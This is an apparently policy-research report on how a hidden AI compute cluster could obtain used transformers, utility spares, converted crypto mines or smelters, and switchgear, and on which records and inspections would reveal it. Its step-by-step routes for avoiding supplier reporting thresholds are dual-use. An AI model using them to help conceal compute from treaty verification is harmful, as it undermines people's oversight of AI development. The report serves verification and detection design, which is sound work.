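The model cluster needs about 42 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA and, if it connects to the grid, two or three main transformers of 60 MVA. Both kinds are available second-hand, but the small ones are far easier to get. In late 2026 an evader could probably equip every data hall with used transformers within a few months. To get a matching set of main transformers, the evader would have to be lucky or plan the site around what was for sale.

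### Shortages, prices and waits

Wood Mackenzie estimates that American supply in 2025 fell about 30% short of demand for power transformers, the class that includes the main units, and 10% short for distribution transformers (POWER, *Transformers in 2026*). The shortage may last. A Johns Hopkins University study, described in Tuddenham (2026), *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, projects a shortfall of almost 15% over the next four years if demand for transformers stays high, and about 25% if trade is also disrupted. If demand grows modestly, the study projects that supply would meet it.

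Transformer prices have risen by about 80% in five years, according to Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026). Recent European contracts for 50 to 100 MVA units were priced at $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, according to the research firm Rystad, cited in Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. At those prices, a 60 MVA unit would cost about $2 million, though American prices may be higher.

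The 128-week average wait quoted earlier covers power transformers of all sizes. Rystad puts the wait at more than 12 months for units above 20 MVA and more than 24 months for units above 100 MVA. A 60 MVA unit may therefore take closer to one year than two and a half. POWER also quotes a broker who denies any shortage and offers substation transformers within 12 to 14 months of approved drawings. The broker has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with Rystad's figures.

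Waits for small units also vary widely around their 30-week average. Data centers mostly use three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which sit in a locked steel cabinet on a concrete base. Giga Energy, which sells them, puts the wait at 40 weeks or more. Maddox Industrial Transformer's *Beating the Transformer Bottleneck*, a sponsored article, gives 60 to 80 weeks for new distribution transformers and one to four weeks for the company's own rebuilt ones. Sellers with stock have a reason to overstate factory waits. Even compared with the 30-week average, though, a rebuilt unit would save about half a year.

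Used distribution transformers are also cheap. One dealer asked $37,500 for a reconditioned 2.5 MVA unit in 2025. In 2026, other dealers asked $25,000 each for three matching 2 MVA units and $57,670 for a single 2 MVA unit. Maddox says rebuilding a transformer saves 10–40% of the price of a new one.

Sellers of large used transformers rarely publish a price. In August 2026, however, one listing offered a 336 MVA generator transformer from 2012 for $850,000, including a 230 kV circuit breaker. That is about $2,500 per MVA, less than a tenth of Rystad's figure for new units. Very large transformers generally cost less per MVA, but this one also converts 230 kV to 15.5 kV, which suits only certain power stations. Such a low price during a shortage suggests that many buyers have trouble finding a suitable transformer, not just any transformer.

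| | Main transformer, 60 MVA | Distribution transformer, 2.5 MVA | Medium-voltage switchgear |
|---|---|---|---|
| New price | $1.8–2.1 million (Europe) | No reliable public figure | Up 45–50% since 2020 |
| New lead time | Over 12 months | 30 to 80 weeks, depending on the source | 24–32 weeks |
| Used price | No reliable public figure at this size | About $25,000–58,000, including 2 MVA units | No reliable public figure |
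| Used lead time | Days if in stock and sound; unknown if it needs major parts | 1–4 weeks (one seller) | No reliable public figure |
| Stock on one marketplace, mid-2026 | About 12 units of 60–71 MVA | 192 listings | Not counted |

At $37,500 each, the model cluster's 42 small transformers would cost about $1.6 million. If that were 40% below the new price, the evader would save $1 million on a site with $3 billion of chips. The evader would therefore buy used units to get them sooner and from a seller that may have no duty to report.

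### How a transformer ages

The copper and steel in a transformer can last for many decades. The part that ages is the paper around the windings, which insulates each turn of wire from the next. Heat, water and oxygen break down its fibres until it becomes brittle. Engineers commonly estimate the speed of ageing from the temperature T of the hottest point in the windings, in degrees Celsius:

ageing rate = e^(15,000 ÷ 383 − 15,000 ÷ (T + 273))

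At 110 °C, a transformer's insulating paper has a relative ageing rate of 1 and lasts 180,000 hours, or about 20 years, by one common criterion. At 120 °C it ages 2.7 times as fast. Most transformers run cooler than 110 °C for most of their lives, which is why many still work after 40 years.

Two years of service would use up about 10% of the insulating paper's life at 110 °C, and 26% at 120 °C. An evader who needs only two years could therefore accept a transformer that a utility would scrap, much as they could accept a turbine close to its next overhaul. The risk is sudden failure. A nearby short circuit jerks the windings, and a long road journey can loosen them. Either may tear brittle paper, even if the transformer tested well in the seller's yard.

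Buyers learn most about an old transformer from its oil. Faults break down the oil and paper insulation into gases that stay dissolved in the oil, and a laboratory can measure them in a small sample. Acetylene points to arcing, ethylene to very hot oil, hydrogen to small electrical discharges, and carbon monoxide to overheated paper. One sample can mislead if the oil was recently cleaned or replaced, which removes the gases but not the damage, so buyers want several years of results. The tests that Maddox lists for rebuilt units also include insulation resistance, the ratio of turns between the windings, impedance and power losses.

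### How a shop restores one

A light refurbishment involves replacing gaskets and gauges, drying the insulation and cleaning the oil. Bushings and tap changers take more work. A bushing is the insulated terminal that carries a conductor through the steel tank. If it fails, it can start a fire. A tap changer adjusts the output voltage by switching a few turns of the winding in or out. Its contacts wear, especially if it switches under load.

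Waiting for bushings can delay a repair. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year lead times for them. Common 138 kV bushings may arrive sooner, but a shop without a spare might have to take one from another transformer. A used main transformer with a cracked bushing could therefore take longer to get running than a new one would take to arrive.

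If the windings have failed, the shop has to rewind them with new copper and paper. This largely restores the insulation and lets the shop change the voltage. Rewinding is routine for a 2.5 MVA unit, but for a 60 MVA unit it amounts to building much of a new transformer.

Maddox argues that a transformer with years of service has already survived the manufacturing faults that destroy some new units when they are first switched on. That is a fair point, but the transformer's paper insulation may still be worn out. Warranties are a better guide to a seller's confidence. Maddox gives a three-year warranty on rebuilt units, which is longer than a hidden cluster might run. The $37,500 transformer came with a one-year warranty, and the $25,000 ones with 30 days.

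### Fitting an old transformer to a new site

A main transformer's high-voltage side has to match the voltage of the transmission line, and its low-voltage side has to match that of the site's switchgear. Taps can usually adjust this by about 5% either way, so a 138 kV transformer can't work on a 115 kV line at full output.

The way the three phases connect also matters. Many used transformers of this size come from power stations, where they raised a generator's voltage for the grid. They can usually run in reverse, but the low-voltage side often has no neutral point to connect to earth. The site would then also need to buy a grounding transformer, which is a modest expense.

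Impedance affects how transformers in parallel share a load. For two units of equal rating, A and B:

A's share = impedance of B ÷ (impedance of A + impedance of B)

Two used transformers advertised in May 2026 had impedances of 6.5% and 10.35%. If two 60 MVA units with those impedances ran in parallel, the lower-impedance unit would take 61% of the load. It would reach its limit when the pair carried 98 MVA instead of 120. The site could then run at about 93 MW, and roughly 7,000 H100-equivalents would have to stay off.

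Small voltage differences also cause problems. If both impedances were 6.5% and one transformer were set one 2.5% tap step away from the other, a current of about a fifth of the rated value would circulate between them, heating the windings without supplying any load. An evader can avoid both problems by giving each transformer its own group of halls, but then has less flexibility if one fails.

Impedance also limits the current in a short circuit. A 2.5 MVA transformer at 480 volts delivers about 3,000 amperes at full load. With the $37,500 unit's impedance of 5.71%, a short circuit could draw about 53,000 amperes. At 4% it could draw 75,000, which is too much for a switchboard built to withstand 65,000.

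Large transformers often have several ratings, one for each stage of cooling. A 36/48/60 MVA unit carries 36 MVA without fans or pumps and 60 MVA with all of them running. Two such units with broken fans and pumps would support only 68 MW. A reporting rule needs to specify which rating counts, since a 50 MVA threshold would miss this model if the seller reported the lowest figure.

Older designs can also waste more power. An extra loss of 0.3% would take 0.3 MW from the model cluster, enough for 300 H100-equivalents. That loss would matter little to an evader. A transformer with the wrong voltage would be a much more expensive problem, because the evader would have to rewind it or redesign the substation.

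### Three large units or 42 small ones

One online marketplace had 4,071 listings for three-phase transformers in May 2026. Only 11 had a top rating between 60 and 71 MVA, and two of those appear to be the same machine offered by different sellers. Some listings offered more than one unit, so there were about 12 transformers, at least one of them new. Two were for 69 kV lines, two for 115 kV, two for 138 kV and five for 230 kV, and one could connect at either 120 or 240 kV.

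Only one listing offered three identical units. They dated from 1990, had been reconditioned, and converted 230 kV to 13.8 kV, so on paper they would have suited the model cluster. A utility replacing a failed transformer at a 138 kV substation could not have used them, but an evader that hasn't chosen a site can buy the transformers first and then look for land beside a line of the right voltage. It would still need the utility to supply 100 MW there.

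The same marketplace had better-matched sets among its new transformers. Resellers offered batches of two to eight identical units with top ratings of 75 to 100 MVA. Some were still in production, and one batch of eight was ready to ship. Two of the 100 MVA units would cover the model cluster, and either could carry nearly all of its load alone. As with packaged turbines, a report from the maker would name only the reseller. Resale of new units may be a larger reporting gap than refurbishment, since new units need no repair and come in sets.

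The 2.5 MVA units are easier to find. The marketplace had 192 listings for that size in June 2026. If only a quarter of them suited the site's voltage and each offered one unit, there would be 48 usable units, more than the 42 the model cluster needs. The units don't have to be identical, because each can feed its own switchboard.

Standardization makes it easier to substitute a refurbished transformer for a new one. The City of Columbus's *Transformers* (2019), a purchasing specification for the city's electric utility, lists nine standard sizes up to 2.5 MVA and two standard output voltages, including the 480 volts common in American data centers. But a contractor at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State needed an unusual grounding arrangement for two 1.5 MVA units, according to CPCCo's *T-Plant Pad-Mount 13.8kV-480V Transformer Purchase Specification* (2024).

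One seller had 60 identical 2.5 MVA transformers, more than enough for the whole cluster. Their output was 575 volts, which is common for wind turbines but 20% too high for 480-volt equipment. Taps normally can't correct a difference that large, so the evader would have to rewind the transformers or feed them at an unusual voltage. Several smaller batches at 480 volts would be more useful.

Buying 42 at once may not look odd either. Maddox reports that a new data center campus often needs hundreds of transformers, and it keeps thousands of new ones in stock for customers who need them quickly. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend more standard designs so that one transformer can replace another. That would ease the shortage for all buyers, including an evader who needs a matching set of large transformers.

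### Would switchgear hold up the project?

Reconditioned breakers are common at low and medium voltage. Many designs stayed in production for decades, and the breaker often slides out of its cabinet, so a shop can clean it, replace its contacts and test it on a bench. The US National Electrical Code allows shops to recondition these larger breakers but not the small moulded-case type in ordinary panels. But a replacement breaker has to fit the cabinet, and a complete set of matching used cabinets is harder to find than a single breaker.

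New medium-voltage switchgear takes 24 to 32 weeks to arrive, according to Rystad, down from the 44-week average Wood Mackenzie reported for mid-2025. Switchgear might therefore be the last equipment to arrive for an evader with used turbines and used distribution transformers. The wait would delay the project by some months but not stop it, and the evader could order the switchgear at the start and prepare the site in the meantime.

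New high-voltage breakers take longer to get. Rystad puts the wait at two to three years in Europe and North America, which could be longer than the wait for a new 60 MVA transformer. But the model cluster needs only a few, and could use any suitable second-hand ones. One dealer's inventory includes a 145 kV breaker that can carry 1,200 amperes, nearly three times the current the cluster would draw at 138 kV. The wait could delay a grid-connected site if the buyer accepted only new equipment, but a site with its own turbines may not need high-voltage breakers.

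### The paper trail of a used transformer

Every large transformer has a nameplate that gives its maker, serial number, voltages, ratings, impedance and weight. The Columbus specification calls for two on each unit, one inside the cabinet door and one outside. Some resale advertisements print the serial number, which an investigator could use to ask the maker who first bought the transformer. But the maker may no longer exist. Westinghouse and McGraw-Edison, whose names appear on many of the large used units for sale, left the business decades ago, and any surviving records passed to successor companies.

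The factory test report is more detailed. It gives measured losses and impedance, which differ slightly even between transformers of the same design, so an investigator could use it to identify a transformer with a missing nameplate. Repair shops keep their own test results, and oil laboratories often file theirs by serial number. One reseller advises buyers to ask for maintenance, oil-test and loading records. These documents normally pass from seller to buyer, and an authority would see them only if it asked.

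Moving a main transformer creates a public record. One used 60 MVA unit weighed 158,400 pounds, including 4,555 gallons of oil. It would still weigh about 124,000 pounds drained, and a truck and its load normally need a permit if they weigh more than 80,000 pounds together on American interstate highways. The haulier would have to apply to each state on the route. A permit typically covers the load, the route and the dates, so an investigator could use it to find the site. But states issue these permits to protect roads and bridges, and the application may name only the haulier.

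Moving the small transformers would leave no such record, because they wouldn't need an overweight permit. The $37,500 unit weighs 13,200 pounds, so an ordinary truck could carry three, and all 42 would fit in 14 truckloads.

| Record | Who normally holds it | Does it reach an authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate and serial number | The owner; the maker has a copy of the details | Not routinely on resale, though an inspector on site can read them |
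| Factory test report | The maker and the first buyer | Not routinely |
| Repair and oil-test records | The owner, repair shop and laboratory | Not routinely |
| Heavy-haul permit | The haulier and each state on the route | Yes, for main transformers |
| Import record | The importer and customs | Yes, if the transformer crosses a border |

A few other rules create records of individual transformers. Owners of old transformers with high concentrations of PCBs, toxic chemicals once used in insulating fluid, have had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency. The oil in one main transformer is enough to bring many sites under federal spill-prevention rules, but the owner usually keeps the required plan on site. A utility will ask for a transformer's ratings and impedance before connecting it, but by then the utility already knows about the site.

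The same transformer can appear under two sellers' names, as the 336 MVA unit seems to have done in August 2026. If resale reports included serial numbers, an authority could recognise duplicates and follow a transformer through several owners, although it would still have to find out where the last owner had put the unit.

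## Could a builder draw on utility spares or take over a site that already has a substation?

Utilities keep spare large transformers for emergencies, and a disused factory or cryptocurrency mine may still have a complete substation. A private evader would struggle to get a utility's spare, but a state that owns its utilities could move one. Either could use an old site. Old sites are also a bigger gap in supplier reporting than spares, because the makers sold their main transformers years before any duty to report began.

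### Why utilities keep spares

A utility that loses a large transformer usually can't buy a replacement from stock. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, put the wait for a new one at two to four years, up from months in 2020. In November 2026, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* still reported waits of more than three years for some orders. Based on the Rystad figures, the 60 MVA units in the model cluster probably take closer to one year.

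Transformers fail because of age, lightning, storms and, occasionally, gunfire. In April 2013, attackers with rifles disabled several at the Metcalf substation in California. The damage exceeded $15 million and took nearly a month to repair, according to ICF's *Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2016), a background study for the Energy Department.

Most of the utilities interviewed for GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) keep spare equipment. "Cold" spares sit in storage, and "hot" spares are connected to the grid but not essential to it. Some utilities said they couldn't afford spare transformers of 100 MVA or more, which can cost up to $10 million each. One utility had paid over $400,000 to move a transformer of that size about 275 miles.

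An illustrative calculation shows how much a utility gives up when it parts with a spare. Suppose it runs 100 interchangeable 60 MVA transformers, 1% of them fail each year, and a replacement takes two years. It should expect two failures during that wait. If failures are independent, then

chance of exactly k failures = e^(−2) × 2^k ÷ k!

Adding up the chances gives the risk of having more failures than spares:

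| Spares held | Chance of running short during a two-year wait |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 1 | 59% |

If this utility had four spares and sold two to the model cluster, its risk of running short would rise from 5% to 32%.

### How American utilities share them

Sharing spare transformers lets a utility keep fewer of its own. The best-known scheme is the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP), which the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, set up in 2006. Each member must keep a set number of transformers available to other members, but has to share them only after an act of terrorism and a presidential declaration of emergency. STEP had 56 member utilities in March 2016, according to Canary Media's *For grid resiliency, Midwest utility joins others in sharing critical transmission equipment*, and 57 in GAO's 2023 count.

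The institute also runs SpareConnect, a confidential website where owners of grid equipment and power plants can find each other and negotiate a loan or sale. Grid Assurance, a company that was only a proposal when ICF reviewed it in 2016, buys equipment and stores it for subscribers. A fourth program, RESTORE, finds replacement equipment for members of a forum of transmission companies.

| Program | Members | Who holds the transformers | When a member can get one |
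|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | 57 (March 2023) | Each member | After terrorism and a presidential declaration |
| SpareConnect | 120 (March 2023) | Each member; no shared stock | In an emergency or unusual failure, if the owner agrees |
| Grid Assurance | 31 companies in parts of 28 states (March 2023) | The company, in secure warehouses | After an attack, severe storm, earthquake or similar event that the subscriber declares |
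| RESTORE | 18 companies, covering 40 utilities (October 2022) | Members | After a disaster or attack that cuts off customers or threatens grid stability |

These are counts of members, and GAO gives no total for the transformers they hold. Most small utilities don't join these programs. None of the cooperatives or municipal utilities that GAO interviewed belonged to one, so mainly they, and perhaps neighbouring utilities, know about any spares they have.

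The United States has no federal stockpile of spares. Congress asked the Energy Department in 2015 to plan one, but the department advised against it in a 2017 study, preferring to build on the industry's own programs. Utilities and other experts later told GAO that a federal reserve would need many different designs and would compete with utilities for scarce factory slots. NIAC revived the idea in 2024, but the trade publication Utility Dive reported that its reserve would not be physical.

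Much of the shared stock would not suit the model cluster. The studies by ICF and GAO concern transformers of 100 MVA or more, and many of that size convert one transmission voltage to another, such as 345 kV to 138 kV. A data center would still need a second set to reach 34.5 or 13.8 kV. Spares of around 60 MVA that convert transmission voltage to those levels in one step are more likely to be in an individual utility's yard.

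### Asking a utility for one

An AI company, or a shell buyer acting for it, can't join STEP or Grid Assurance because it owns no transmission lines. SpareConnect admits owners of power plants, which might include a developer with its own turbines. But the other members know the industry well enough to wonder why a newcomer needs a 60 MVA transformer, and any of them can refuse the request.

Persuading a utility to sell its spares would be harder than paying for them. If the evader offered $6 million each for two transformers, three times the European price of new ones, the total would be 0.4% of what its chips cost. But it would have to find a utility manager willing to weaken the grid by selling to a stranger. If the utility had charged its customers for the spare, it might also have to explain the sale to its state regulator. Regulators approved transfers under STEP in advance, but that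 approval would not cover a private sale.

A private evader would do better to ask for electricity as an ordinary customer. Utilities often own the substation that serves a large site, and one with a suitable spare transformer could use it to connect the customer sooner. The utility would still own the transformer, so no supplier would report the evader as a buyer. The utility would know where the 100 MW was going, but not necessarily what it was for. A verifier would have to look for the site in connection records, because equipment reports would name only the utility.

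Utilities are more willing to part with old transformers. GAO found that some utilities order replacements early because of the long waits, which can mean retiring units that still work. Those units may end up with the dealers and repair shops described earlier.

### When the state owns the utility

A state utility can provide spares without a sale, and it may have so many that losing two or three makes little difference. Suppose its grid has 10,000 interchangeable transformers of this size, with the same failure rate and wait as before. It should expect 200 failures in two years. With 225 spares, its chance of running short is about 4%, and taking two raises that to about 5%.

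Real grids contain many designs, so the useful pool would be smaller, but a national utility can still spare a transformer much more easily than a small company can. Its warehouses may also hold many of the 42 distribution transformers.

For a country that makes its own transformers, using spares mainly saves time, perhaps a year or more for the main transformers. A country that imports them gains more, because its foreign suppliers would have no new project to report and would see only a utility ordering replacements later.

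### The replacement order

No matter who takes a utility's spare transformer, the utility has to buy another if it wants the same protection as before. Under a 50 MVA threshold, the maker would report that order, and the report could be entirely true, since a real utility would be buying a normal transformer for a real substation yard.

The report could also come too late. Suppose a state utility moves two spares to a cluster in January 2027 and orders replacements in March. The authority could learn of the replacements that spring if suppliers must report orders, but if they report only deliveries, the report would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, and in 2030 if delivery takes three years. A cluster that needs only a year or two could have finished its work by then. The utility could delay the report further by putting off the order and accepting the extra risk of having fewer spares.

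Ordinary purchases would hide the replacements well. A grid with 10,000 transformers and a 1% failure rate replaces about 100 a year, and chance alone would often move that figure by ten in either direction. Two extra orders would not stand out. The eighteen 60 MVA units for a 1,000 MW cluster would make the year's total unusual but not alarming.

Rising demand makes a missing spare even harder to detect, because an analyst would have trouble telling the order that replaces it from the many orders for new substations. American demand for substation transformers rose 116% between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026). A missing spare would be easiest to notice at a small utility that isn't expanding. A utility with 100 transformers would expect one failure a year, so two unexplained orders would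 be worth a telephone call.

### What inventory records would show

A verifier could check for missing spares instead of waiting for utilities to replace them. Some grid operators already collect part of the information needed. PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces* advises transmission owners in its region to back up critical equipment that has a long lead time. A national reliability standard also requires planners to study what happens if major transmission equipment with a lead time of a year or more is unavailable because there is no spare. PJM (2023) asked its transmission owners for the information it needed for that study.

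A utility that gave away its only spare might therefore have to report that it no longer had one, but the report would not show where the transformer went. The standard also might not cover a 60 MVA unit that serves local customers. According to GAO, another grid operator requires utilities to describe their spares and sharing agreements, but only if they own transmission equipment and take part in its market.

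To find a diverted transformer, an authority would need a running account from each utility:

missing spares = opening stock + deliveries − installed − sold or scrapped − closing stock

If a utility starts the year with 12 spares, receives 5, installs 4, scraps 1 and ends with 10, 2 are missing. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of calculation to look for missing uranium.

A dishonest utility could make its records balance by listing the two units as installed or scrapped. Serial numbers would make this riskier, because an inspector could go to the named substation and read the nameplate. Without serial numbers, a utility could also put a worn-out unit in its yard in place of a missing spare and report the right total. Hot spares complicate the count, since the same transformer can be both in service and in reserve.

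When GAO reported in 2023, the United States had no complete national list of utility spares. Some utility officials suggested that the government compile one so that utilities could find replacements more easily. Congress had already told the Energy Department to assess the country's transformer reserves by May 2022, but the department had not finished by July 2023. A national list would need tight security, because a saboteur could use it to identify the substations that would be hardest to repair.

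### Mines with the power already connected

An evader who takes over an old industrial site may not need to buy any main transformers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, enough for about 100 model clusters. If that total covers all 137 sites, the average is 75 MW per site. The largest sites reach 500 MW.

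The count dates from 2024 and is probably out of date. Several mining companies have since openly converted sites to AI, so a new owner who replaces a mine's computers would look less suspicious. The grid connections will probably remain after the mining stops.

A cryptocurrency mine is the closest match to an AI cluster because it already supplies a large, steady flow of power to thousands of small machines. It has main transformers, medium-voltage switchgear and rows of distribution transformers, which may deliver a voltage that AI servers can use. In the best case for the evader, they would buy no transformers, so suppliers would have nothing to report.

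The local utility might not notice the change either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, data centers and some factories all draw power at a high, nearly constant rate, so the size of a load doesn't identify it as AI. The utility could still find smaller clues in how demand varies. Many American miners switch off when electricity is expensive, which an evader in a hurry would not want to do. Large training runs can also make demand rise and fall sharply within seconds as thousands of chips pause together.

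New reliability rules may make large crypto mines more visible. The standards FERC ordered would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026). In mid-October they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. They would cover a 100 MW mine on a 138 kV line both before and after its conversion to AI. The grid operator would know that it was a computing site, but not necessarily which chips it used.

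### Should inspectors visit aluminium smelters?

A smelter makes aluminium by passing a very large current through molten salt, day and night. One that produces 200,000 tonnes a year needs about 320 MW, at a typical 14 MWh per tonne. It has a substation sized for that load and very large buildings.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a secret data center. The proposal is part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Satellite images easily show the transmission lines that serve a very large load, but inspectors would have to look inside a smelter because its lines could be mistaken for those of ordinary smelting.

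Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, countries would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day. By day 10, they would have found those above 1,000, and international inspectors would be investigating sites with very high or unusual power use, including smelters and desalination plants. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as useful only for clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the inspections would mainly catch large clusters, such as the model cluster, that their owners had failed to declare on the first day.

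The idea works for a closed smelter, where a single visit would show whether the site is being used for chips. A working smelter is harder to check, because the owner of the 320 MW smelter, for example, could shut down a third of it, use the freed 100 MW or so for chips and keep making metal in the rest. An inspector would have to see every building.

Production records offer a way to choose which smelters to visit. The power that a smelter should need is roughly

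MW = tonnes of aluminium per year × 14 ÷ 8,760

With 100 MW diverted to chips, the smelter would make about 63,000 tonnes less metal a year and need about 125,000 tonnes less alumina, the refined ore from which aluminium is made. If its electricity use stayed the same while its alumina deliveries fell by a third, an inspector should go there first. National totals would not reveal the diversion, because China makes over 40 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 64,000 MW, and the model cluster would use less than 0.2% of that.

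The United States has only a handful of working smelters, so inspectors there would have far more cryptocurrency mines to visit. Inspecting a mine also takes more expertise, because AI servers are harder to tell apart from mining machines than from smelting equipment. The inspector would also need to check every container and shed.

### What the builder would still have to buy

How much new equipment the evader needs depends on what the site used to do.

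| | Cryptocurrency mine | Aluminium smelter | Other heavy factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | Probably none | Probably none | None if the connection is large enough |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Little | Some | Some |
| 2.5 MVA distribution transformers | Few, if the voltage suits | Up to 42 | Some, up to 42 |
| Cooling | Nearly all | Nearly all | Most |
| AI chips, servers and network | All | All | All |

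A smelter needs the most electrical work because its machines run on direct current, supplied by special transformers and rectifiers at voltages and currents that a data center can't use. The evader could keep the incoming substation but would have to install ordinary distribution transformers behind it. Under a limit of 50 MVA per buyer per year, buying those 42 units could still trigger a report, whereas taking over a mine with suitable transformers would not.

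At a disused site, the utility may also have promised the capacity to another customer, and the old owner may have sold the transformers or let them deteriorate. Few ordinary factories ever had a 100 MW supply. Besides smelters, the most likely candidates are steelworks, chip factories, and large paper and chemical plants.

Cooling equipment is the hardest purchase to avoid. Most mines blow outside air through their machines, but densely packed AI servers usually need chilled water or liquid cooling. If the model cluster's servers use 80 of its 100 MW, the site has to remove 80 MW of heat, or about 22,700 tons of refrigeration. That would take about 57 air-cooled chillers of 400 tons each, or fewer large water-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Some liquid-cooled designs need fewer chillers, but they still need large outdoor units to release the heat. A satellite analyst comparing old and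 new images of a mine could spot this outdoor equipment if the mine were on a watch list.

A threshold based on site capacity would miss a converted site if it counted only equipment delivered after the rule took effect. A mine whose transformers arrived in 2021 would start at zero and could stay there even after its owner installed 100,000 chips. To close this gap, an authority would need a starting list of all sites with large connections, including unused ones. Utilities could compile most of the list from their own records, but a state hiding a cluster could leave that site out.

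## What does each route cost the evader?

Staying below a reporting threshold costs little compared with the model cluster itself, and buying used turbines may even save money. The bigger drawbacks are that expensive chips may wait months for power and that somebody may notice the project.

### What a gigawatt costs

The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers by satellite, estimates their cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which excludes power for cooling. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and buildings, land and utility works for $12 billion. The typical cost is $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling. The model cluster draws 100 MW in total, so it would cost about $3 billion.

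Other estimates are higher. The broker Bernstein puts a gigawatt at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates $41 billion. The chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, has given a figure of $47 billion for a site using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). The sources don't always make clear whether a gigawatt includes the power used for cooling. Together the estimates give $3 billion to $4.7 billion for the model cluster, and the calculations here use $3.5 billion.

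Bernstein also published a breakdown in November 2025. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5% and uninterruptible power supplies 4%. Combining those shares with Epoch AI's split between computing and construction gives:

| Part of the model cluster | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
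| Chips, servers and network | 68% | $2.4 billion |
| Power equipment | 15% | $0.5 billion |
| Building, cooling, land and the rest | 17% | $0.6 billion |

The delay calculations below use the earlier figure of $3 billion for chips. Using the table's $2.4 billion instead would make the results a fifth lower.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 100,000 actual H100s would need about 130 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW. Newer chips need less power for the same work. xAI's Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI, or about 0.85 kW each before cooling.

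### What if power equipment cost twice as much?

An evader might pay extra for quick delivery, a less efficient design or a seller who asks few questions. The next table shows how much a 50% or 100% premium would add to the cost of a $3.5 billion cluster.

| Equipment | Normal cost | 50% premium | 100% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, at the unit prices given earlier | $9 million | $4.5 million (0.1%) | $9 million (0.3%) |
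| Transformers, at Bernstein's share | $175 million | $88 million (2.5%) | $175 million (5%) |
| Generators and turbines | $210 million | $105 million (3%) | $210 million (6%) |
| All power equipment | $525 million | $263 million (7.5%) | $525 million (15%) |

The two transformer figures differ by a factor of about 20. Bernstein's category probably includes switchgear, cabling and installation, since the transformers alone would cost far less than $175 million. Epoch AI's cost model supports the lower figure. It puts utility works, mainly substations, at only $20 million a year for a 1 GW site, 金融界 reports. Epoch AI converts the upfront cost of long-lived facilities into a yearly charge of about 13% of that cost, so $20 million a year implies about $150 million up front, or $15 million for a site the size of the model cluster.

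Companies that buy openly have already faced a premium of this size. Gas turbine prices have risen 50%, yet customers are reserving factory slots years ahead (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). The consultancy CRA (2025) suggests that generating capacity and energy may be a relatively small part of data center economics. If companies that buy openly accept these prices to get power sooner, an evader with a stronger motive probably would too.

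It is safer to assume that chips' share of the total will stay roughly the same than that it will grow. If it did grow, the premium might matter even less. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Nvidia puts its potential revenue per gigawatt at about $18 billion for its Hopper chips, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, according to SiliconANGLE, but the last figure is higher than Bernstein's estimate for an entire Vera Rubin data center.

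### The price of waiting

If chips worth C lose a fraction d of their value each year, a delay of t years costs

cost of delay = C × d × t

If a cluster's chips are worth $3 billion and lose 30% of their value a year, a six-month delay costs the evader $450 million. A 50% premium on all the cluster's power equipment would cost much less than that, and a 100% premium would cost as much as seven months of delay. Each day of delay costs about $2.5 million, more than the price of a new 60 MVA transformer.

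The 30% is an illustration, because good resale prices for AI chips are hard to find. Other ways of estimating the loss give a range around it:

| Basis for the estimate | Value lost per year | Cost of a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment lasts seven years | 14% | $210 million |
| Foxconn's figures for depreciation | 24% | $360 million |
| Illustration | 30% | $450 million |
| Equipment lasts three years | 33% | $500 million |
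| New chips do 1.6 times as much per watt each year | 38% | $570 million |

The lifespans are the two alternatives Epoch AI tests in its cost model. Foxconn's chairman put depreciation at six times the yearly power bill of $1.3 billion. That comes to $7.8 billion, or 24% of the $32 billion the server racks would cost. The last row uses the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, and assumes power is so scarce that a chip's value depends only on its performance per watt.

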